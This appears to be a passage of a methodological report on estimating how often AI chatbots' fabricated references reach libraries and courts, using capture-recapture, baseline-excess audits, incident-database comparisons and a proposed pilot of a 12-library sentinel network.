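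Multipliers also go out of date. *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community* (Rowland, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the British figures from the previous study, IID2, are no longer reliable. More people now seek advice online, by telephone or from a pharmacist, laboratories use more sensitive tests, and babies are vaccinated against rotavirus. Chatbot users' habits have changed faster than patients', so a network would probably have to repeat its survey every year or two.

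### Comparing overlapping lists

An analyst who has two lists of the same kind of event can estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists count animals this way, and call the method capture–recapture. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. The formula is:

total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both lists

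If the lists are independent and list B contains 80 percent of the entries on list A, list B should contain about 80 percent of all the events.

US court decisions about AI-fabricated citations offer something to practise on, because several organisations list them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database. The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to these decisions, so a librarian can search for the warnings and count them. The UNC Law Library compared all three in early June 2026:

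| List | Federal decisions | State and territorial decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Nobody appears to have published how many decisions Lexis and Westlaw have in common, so the overlaps below are assumptions:

| Assumed overlap | On at least one of the two lists | Estimated total | Missing from both |
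|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 986 | 1,012 | 26 |
| 600 | 1,086 | 1,181 | 95 |

With an overlap of 700, the estimated total is lower than the 1,058 decisions Charlotin had already found. If the true overlap is that large, either the lists use different criteria or they are not independent.

The lists almost certainly aren't independent. A federal judge's long opinion fining a well-known law firm is likely to be on every list, while a two-page order from a state court may be on none. Decisions that are easy to find increase the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. In the extreme case, if Westlaw's editors copied all their entries from Lexis, the overlap would be 797 and the formula would give a total of 889, the length of the Lexis list, no matter how many decisions both had missed.

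Separate estimates for federal and state courts reduce the bias. If the overlap of 700 consisted of 590 federal and 110 state decisions, the estimates would be 736 and 298, for a total of 1,034, compared with 1,012 from the combined lists. That is still too low to be consistent with Charlotin's list. According to Gibbons and colleagues, epidemiologists prefer at least three lists because a third helps to deal with related lists. Charlotin's database could be the third here.

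The decisions have names, so anyone with access to the lists could count the real overlap. The same is possible in Britain, where the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker. It reached 100 cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). That number includes suspected cases, so an analyst would have to remove any that don't meet the other list's criteria.

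The lists should also date from the same week. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts Charlotin's worldwide total at more than 2,000 by November, and Vaquill, a company blog, counted 1,492 US decisions in the database on October 12. Comparing the October count with the June list from Lexis would treat four months of new decisions as ones that Lexis had missed.

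Even a perfect estimate would cover only court decisions. The UNC librarian notes that these lists include only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, likewise says the database doesn't cover the wider set of fake citations in court filings. A fake citation that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer checks won't appear on any list, so comparing lists can't reveal it.

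A library could apply the method to its own records. Suppose desk staff log 30 cases during a year, a second person later finds 40 by searching the saved emails, and 24 cases are on both lists. The estimate is 50 cases (30 × 40 ÷ 24). The true number is probably higher, since the desk staff and the second person are both likely to overlook the most convincing fabrications. The estimate also excludes cases among people who never contacted the library.

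### Measuring the excess over an earlier baseline

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone got references from a chatbot. References that nobody could find in those years therefore show how often a search fails for ordinary reasons. If the share is higher today, AI may account for the difference:

excess share = share not found now − share not found before

Yin used this approach for the audit of 111 million references from papers in four archives, mostly published between 2020 and August 2025. A program extracted each reference's title and searched for a similar one in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1 percent of the references.

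Many of the remaining 4.9 percent were not academic works or had titles that the program had misread. A language model, GPT-4o mini, removed entries that were probably not academic references, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54 percent. Yin's team then searched for the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a matching record there or if several papers had consistently cited a work with the same title.

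The unmatched share stayed roughly level until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Yin treats only the excess over the earlier level as fabricated:

| Archive | References examined | Excess share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
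| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The figure of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection, because the data stop in August and Yin assumed that the trend continued to December. PubMed Central contributes most of the monthly total because it is so large, although its excess share is low.

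A practical advantage of the method is that nobody has to decide whether a particular reference is fabricated. False alarms affect old and new references alike, so most of them cancel out. In the example of 1,000 requests, staff would have flagged 5 percent before chatbots existed, all of them false alarms. They now flag 6.5 percent, an excess of 1.5 percentage points. This is lower than the true 2 percent because staff miss some cases. Dividing it by 0.75, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, gives the true figure.

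Many references go unmatched for reasons unrelated to AI, and the estimate assumes that their share has stayed constant. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references from computing education papers whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's electronic copy of it was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable ways of citing a real work. If publishers changed how they produce those electronic copies, the unmatched share could rise even if AI played no part.

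Yin offers some evidence that AI is responsible. Fields with more abstracts that looked AI-written also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The estimate may be too low, because an invented work that several papers have cited could pass the Google Scholar check.

### Why two audits differ about thirtyfold

The audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, was stricter. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number, out of 125.6 million in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They called a reference fabricated if its number led to a different work and they could not find its title in any of four databases. They also checked some results by hand. According to Badalova and Mayr, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February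 2026.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These figures are much lower than Yin's. The papers had about 39 checked references each, and affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabricated ones. This implies that roughly 0.008 percent of checked references were fabricated in 2025 (1.44 ÷ 458 ÷ 39), about a thirtieth of the 0.27 percent Yin found in PubMed Central that August.

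Much of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references that Topaz's team did not check. An invented article has no DOI or PubMed number of its own, so many fabricated references would have been among them. Yin's estimate, on the other hand, would include any increase in ordinary matching failures since 2022. The true rate for biomedical papers may well lie between the two estimates, but neither audit is enough to determine where.

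The audits agree much better on the trend, since both found growth was steepest from around mid-2024. Neither audit can show who or what fabricated a particular reference. Topaz's team names paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as another possible source.

A count of fabricated references also does not show how much each one matters. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones (quoted in Price, 2026, *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*).

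### Using old loan records as a baseline

A library could measure the excess of failed requests from its interlibrary loan records, which often go back well before 2022. Suppose it received 12,000 requests a year from 2018 to 2022, and lenders could not find the item as cited for about 120 a year, or 1 percent. In 2026 it receives 10,000 requests, and lenders cannot find 180 of the items. At the old rate, 100 requests would have failed, so the excess is 80, or 0.8 percent of requests. Allowing only for chance variation, the excess could be about 50 to 110.

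The baseline may have shifted, though, because readers can now find many articles free online and may ask the library only for the difficult ones. If the 2,000 requests that disappeared were all easy, the library should still expect 120 failures, and the excess is only 60.

Changes in how staff search are a bigger worry. A librarian who suspects that a chatbot invented a citation may give up on it, when a colleague in 2019 would have traced it to a misprint. To check this, the library could mix 200 failed requests from 2019 with 200 from 2026, remove the request dates, and have one person search for all of them again. Both samples would need to be limited to works supposedly published before 2019, because a later publication year would reveal that a request came from 2026.

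The library can also use the old requests to measure how often the searcher wrongly labels a request an AI fabrication, without inventing any test cases. No request from 2019 can come from ChatGPT, so almost any that the searcher labels this way is a false alarm. If the searcher does this for 10 of the 200, the specificity for this kind of request is about 95 percent.

Many libraries delete the details of old loans to protect readers' privacy. These libraries may still have monthly totals, which are enough to calculate an excess but not to repeat the searches.

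### Carrying the uncertainty through

Most of these estimates combine several uncertain numbers. Gibbons and colleagues note that small uncertainties grow quickly when analysts multiply uncertain numbers, and suggest simulation, in which a computer randomly draws a plausible value for each input, calculates the estimate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the 95 percent uncertainty interval. Tam and colleagues did this for IID2 with 100,000 draws.

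The plausible values can come from a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. According to Epitools, a set of online calculators for epidemiologists, if x out of n people did something, the distribution has the parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1.

For the library with 40 recorded cases, suppose that 4 of 200 affected people in the survey contacted the library, that staff recognised 30 of 50 planted fabrications, and that they recorded 25 of 50 recognised cases. The central estimate is still about 6,700 failures, but the interval runs from roughly 2,300 to 18,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the survey. If it had found 40 contacts among 2,000 affected people, the interval would shrink to about 3,800 to 12,000, whereas planting more fabrications would narrow the interval far less.

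The simulation should allow for the fact that contacts from one source are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper raise similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, its program drew 82 whole papers at random instead of single pairs of comments, because comments on one paper resemble each other. It also redrew the error rates of the automatic judge that compared the comments. A library network could draw whole sites too, so that one library with an unusual reading list doesn't make the result look more certain than it is.

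Simulations don't account for assumptions that are wrong. In the same study, people had checked the judge's accuracy only on comparisons that involved AI reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that it was equally accurate when comparing two human reviewers. Likewise, if planted fabrications are easier to spot than real ones, the library's 60 percent recognition chance is too high, and both ends of its interval will be too low.

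### When to publish only a trend

A network should not publish a level if the interval includes zero or is so wide that the figure would mislead. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies a similar rule to a comparison of two test conditions for a language model. After correction for scoring errors, the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. The paper concludes that the result "cannot support a headline," even though there was a 69 percent chance that the difference was above zero.

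Estimating the trend in failures requires less knowledge than estimating how common they are, because the chance that a failure leads someone to contact the site cancels out if it stays constant. But estimating a trend requires many cases. If recorded cases rise from 40 one year to 48 the next, the increase is 20 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 80 percent. With 400 and 480 cases, the range is a rise of 5 to 37 percent.

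The chance of contact may also change. The first British study of stomach bugs, in England in the mid-1990s, found 194 cases and 33.1 visits to a doctor per 1,000 people a year. IID2 found 274 cases and 17.7 visits. Illness had risen by about 40 percent while visits had nearly halved, so officials who tracked only doctor visits would have thought the problem was shrinking. Tam and colleagues suspect more people were looking after themselves at home.

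Chatbot users' habits could change in the same way. A network with a recent user survey could detect such a change and publish an estimate of how many people are affected. Without a survey, it should report only what its sites have recorded, for example that requests for fabricated references at its 12 libraries rose from 1.5 to 1.8 percent of all questions. It should not publish a failure rate per model output unless a company discloses how many references its model produced. The 6,700 failures would mean a failure rate of 10 percent if the model produced 67,000 references, but only 1 percent if it produced 670,000.

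## Testing the network against other records

A network could send complete reports every week and still mislead people if its counts rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI failures. The best test is to compare the counts with a more reliable record of the same events, but nobody seems to keep one for the fabricated references that reach libraries. Organisers would therefore have to rely on partial checks and on the standards health agencies use to judge their own systems.

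### How health agencies judge a surveillance system

The CDC published its checklist in 2001. German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, list nine attributes: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness and stability. They deal with cost separately, under the resources a system needs. Five of the nine, together with cost, matter most for a new library network:

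| Attribute | Meaning | How a library network could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of cases the system detects, or its ability to detect a change in their number | Plant known fabrications and count how many staff report |
| Timeliness | The time between one step and the next | Days from the reader's question to the coordinator's alarm |
| Representativeness | How closely recorded cases resemble all cases | Compare the sites' users with a survey of AI users |
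| Acceptability | People's willingness to take part | Share of invited sites that join and send complete returns |
| Stability | Whether the system works without failing and is available when needed | Number of weeks without usable data |
| Cost | Staff time and money needed to run the system | Hours per site, plus the coordinator's salary |

Improving one attribute can worsen another. If staff report every doubtful request, sensitivity rises, but so do false alarms and the workload, and some sites may leave the network. German and colleagues accept low sensitivity in a system that only follows trends, as long as the sensitivity stays steady. A network should therefore plant fabrications every few months, instead of once, to check whether its sensitivity has changed.

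How quickly a system must report problems depends on what people can do with the information. In one system for tracking shigellosis, an intestinal infection, officials typically heard of a case 11 days after the symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. The same delay does much less harm when a library is learning that an AI model invented a book.

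The cost of a reporting network is easiest to judge when its benefit is known. In 1983, health workers in Kentucky spent $4,299 in staff time and telephone calls actively asking for reports of hepatitis A. They found nine more cases than the usual system would have, treated those patients' contacts and prevented an estimated seven infections, at about $614 per infection. A library network can't do this calculation yet, because nobody knows how much harm a typical fabricated reference causes.

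### Press reports and California's collision record

Abraham and colleagues provide the closest test of an AI monitoring source against a better record. They compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news, with California's official collision reports. Companies that test self-driving cars in the state must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month.

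The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months, but the correlation never exceeded 0.199 and was never statistically significant, so slow reporting does not explain the weak result.

They also assigned each month in both series to one of their six phases of risk. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses such a result on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

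kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement beyond chance is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ 0.903, or 0.062. It is low partly because the database had no incidents in 46 months. Those months fell into the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the official series never entered, so they could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, when about 8 would have done so by chance.

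Finally, Abraham and colleagues used the same statistical method to look for lasting shifts in each series:

| Official collision reports | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | |
| | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

The database showed only two of the five shifts in the official series, and one that the official series did not have. In October 2023 Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one reportedly dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell steeply, from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The press-based series did not show this fall. Its average risk rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage, though the rise was not statistically significant.

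The paper gives the overlap between the series as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The published percentages fit 85 months (13 ÷ 85 = 15.3 percent), so the starting date may be wrong. The series agree so weakly that the discrepancy probably makes little difference to the conclusion.

A bigger reservation is that the two records don't cover the same events. The database includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Teslas that a human driver was supervising, and an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its software. So some of the disagreement comes from different case definitions rather than from journalists' habits.

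Small counts also weaken a correlation. Suppose companies report an average of 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the press has a constant 8 percent chance of covering each one. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.42. If the chance were 80 percent, the correlation would be about 0.95. The observed 0.123 is well below both figures, but small counts could still mislead a library network. A site with one or two cases a week could look unreliable even if its staff were perfectly consistent, so the coordinator should compare pooled monthly counts instead.

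### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues leave the choice of phase to experts because statistics alone recovered so little of the official record. They describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it" in their conference abstract.

They showed how this might work for self-driving cars, setting aside the Tesla incidents and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents come mainly from changes in miles driven. From the reports, they picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that showed Cruise had arrived, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

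According to Abraham and colleagues, this reading identified two of the most important shifts in the official series. The official shifts nearest to the Cruise dates are December 2021 and August 2023, which are six months and two months off. Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves, without convening a panel, and analysed the official record in the same paper, so their knowledge of the official shifts may have influenced the reading.

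Experts are still worth consulting. Someone who knows that Cruise has stopped driving will not mistake a burst of news about Cruise for a rise in collisions, and a librarian may know that one lecturer's reading list caused a rise in requests. A network could test this judgement properly by giving several librarians its records and asking them to write down when fabrications became more or less common. The coordinator would then compare their dates with loan records the librarians had not seen.

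### Checking a network that has no official record

Abraham and colleagues had no official record to check their deepfake results against. The shift they found in March 2022 still appeared when they changed the settings of their statistical methods. But a biased count can give equally stable results, so this stability can't replace an outside check.

Even official records have gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 percent of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, although international rules require investigations. A legal duty to report AI failures to libraries or regulators would help but would not guarantee a complete record.

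A library network would have to combine several weaker checks: planted fabrications, a second search of saved emails, old loan records and audits of published references. It could test its alarm against an event with a known date, such as the newspaper reading list of May 2025. None of these methods would show how many people received a false answer and told nobody.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to grade the evidence that remains. They rank a direct measurement from an authoritative source highest, followed by an estimate built from several partial sources, and then a range suggested by experts. If the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, they make no estimate. A sentinel network would usually supply the second kind of evidence, and could directly measure only its own contacts.

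### Other ways to monitor failures

A network also has to be worth its cost compared with other sources. The costs in this table are rough judgements:

| Source | What it sees | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel sites | Failures that lead someone to ask for help, whichever company made the model | People who never ask, and the number of uses | Moderate: a coordinator and staff time at every site |
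| Company usage logs | False answers that nobody noticed, and the number of uses | What users did afterwards | Low to collect, high to check by hand |
| User surveys | People who never contact an institution, and what they did next | Errors that users didn't notice or have forgotten | Moderate to high, because surveys need repeating |
| Public incident databases | Severe or newsworthy cases of many kinds | Small, private and local cases | Low |
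| Controlled tests | Error rates of different models on the same questions | Real users, and whether an error misled anyone | Low for a small test, higher if experts check the answers |

Incident databases have the broadest scope, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that they over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers might cover AI agents, notes that individual incidents may get less news coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this effect probably far outweighs the extra reports that come with growing public attention. If so, a flat count could hide a rise in failures.

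A controlled test can compare products in a way that no library could, because a library rarely knows how often its readers used each one. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), researchers gave three AI tools the same documents and questions, and found unsupported statements in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents. With so few answers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between ChatGPT and NotebookLM about one time in five, but a larger test could settle the matter with little effort.

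Tests also find errors that would seldom reach a library. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) analyses 59 errors that experts confirmed in answers about heart treatment. The model gave a wrong numerical threshold in 42 percent of them and invented an attribution in only 10 percent.

### Why not use the companies' logs?

The most serious objection to a sentinel network is that logs and surveys would measure failures more directly. Mengesha and colleagues say surveys and company data are needed for harms too diffuse or private for people to report, as most false answers are.

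Logs can give a failure rate, as *K-FinHallu* (2026) shows for a Korean financial chatbot in ordinary use. Human assessors read 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 for errors of some kind. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed that 224, or about half, contained false or unsupported statements. This gives an estimated rate of 21.9 percent of all answers (960 ÷ 2,265 × 224 ÷ 434), assuming that the other flagged answers were similar and that the assessors missed nothing. A library lacks the denominator for such a rate, which is a count of answers that includes the sound ones.

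Researchers outside a company can sometimes work with conversations too. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found the highest rates of false statements, 60 percent, in conversations about mathematics and about dates and times.

The usual reply is that companies hold the logs. The Korean conversations are proprietary, so outsiders can see only totals. When Mengesha and colleagues estimated harmful conversations about self-harm, they had to rely partly on graphs and relative percentages published by OpenAI, and as of May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. A company's figures also depend on how hard it looks for failures. Stein and colleagues add that large-scale usage data is hard to collect when people run freely available models on their own machines.

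Researchers' access to data may improve in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that the service had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The new duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks.

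It is less clear which data that will include. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" but regard the question as open.

Even with full access to the logs, researchers could rarely tell what a user did after the conversation. OpenAI's logs presumably contained the conversations in which ChatGPT sent people to Soundslice with guitar tablature, but only Soundslice could see the failed uploads that followed. Likewise, a log may contain an invented citation but not the hour a hospital librarian spent looking for it.

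The objection is right about failure rates per use, and a government that could obtain reliable logs should not pay for a sentinel network to estimate those rates. The network is better suited to measuring the burden that false answers place on libraries and help desks, across all companies' models. A library's cases could also serve as an independent check on a company's own estimate of its model's failure rate, if the company disclosed how many references the model gave people in the town and a survey measured how many of those people ask a library for help.

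### A pilot with 6,000 contacts

A pilot should show whether staff can apply the case definition, how common the cases are, and whether the work is bearable. Its size depends on the precision required. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, a simple random sample needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If about 2 percent of contacts are probable or confirmed cases and the margin of error is half a percentage point, the sample needs about 3,000 contacts (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005²).

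Contacts from the same library resemble each other, however, so they carry less information than a random sample. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (contacts per site − 1) × correlation within sites

With 500 contacts per site, a correlation of 0.002 doubles the variance, so the pilot needs about 6,000 contacts. That correlation corresponds to modest differences between libraries, with true shares mostly between 1 and 3 percent.

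Twelve libraries could supply the 6,000 contacts by recording 50 each a week for ten weeks. A library that receives 400 questions a week would record every eighth one. Four libraries with 1,500 contacts each would be too few, because the same correlation would then quadruple the variance and widen the margin to about 0.7 percentage points. The two academic and two public libraries that start the network could still try out the form for a month before the other eight join.

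At 2 percent, the pilot would find about 120 cases. If staff also investigated 180 requests that turned out not to be cases, they would do 300 searches. At up to 20 minutes per search and two minutes per form, the work would take at most 110 hours, or less than an hour a week per library, not counting the coordinator's time.

A librarian at another site should independently judge all 300 suspected requests, seeing the citation and the search notes but nothing about the reader. The coordinator should mix in perhaps 100 ordinary requests so the second librarian can't assume every item is suspicious. Software shouldn't replace this person yet. In the cardiology test, an automatic checker raised 606 flags, but only 284 were true errors and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. Of the answers it flagged in all four versions of the test, 56 percent were wrong, compared with 26 percent of those it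 flagged in only one, which is why repeated judgements are useful.

The coordinator should report kappa as well as plain agreement, because plain agreement can look excellent when cases are rare. Suppose two librarians each flag 20 of 1,000 requests as cases, but only 5 of those requests are the same. They agree on 97 percent of requests, the 5 they both flagged and the 965 neither did, but kappa is only 0.23. This problem is much smaller among the 300 suspected requests, where cases are common.

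The organisers should decide what counts as success before they see any results, because after months of building a network they will be tempted to call almost any result encouraging. German and colleagues recommend setting such standards when planning an evaluation. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise argue, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, that hospitals using medical AI should choose in advance how large a drop in performance they will tolerate, and then use a test with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. Their paper concerns models that make predictions, not chatbots, but the same reasoning applies.

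The thresholds below are proposals, and the participating libraries should agree on them first:

| Measure | Expand | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weekly returns | At least 90% | Under 70% |
| Planted fabrications that staff report | At least 60%, with no clear decline over the ten weeks | Under 30% |
| Kappa for suspected requests | At least 0.6 | Under 0.4 |
| Probable and confirmed cases among 6,000 contacts | At least 60 | Under 30 |

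The network would expand only if it met all four standards in the middle column, and stop if any result fell into the last column. Anything in between would lead to one more round with a revised form or better training. The limit is 30 cases because fewer would mean that the 12 libraries together recorded under 3 a week, too few to detect most changes quickly. Five planted requests per library, or 60 in total, would measure sensitivity to within about 12 percentage points. Staff should know that some requests are planted, but not which ones, and the coordinator must remove the planted requests from the count.

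Ten weeks are too short to test whether the counts follow a trend. A second round at the same 12 libraries a year later would help, because stable differences between the libraries would largely cancel out. Comparing the two rounds would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent, but would probably miss a rise to 2.5 percent.

German and colleagues advise caution before closing a system, since restarting it can cost much more than keeping it going. If the pilot fails, the libraries could stop the weekly reports and planted requests but keep the extra field on their loan forms that records whether an item exists. Keeping the field would take little time and would give a later network several years of figures to start from.
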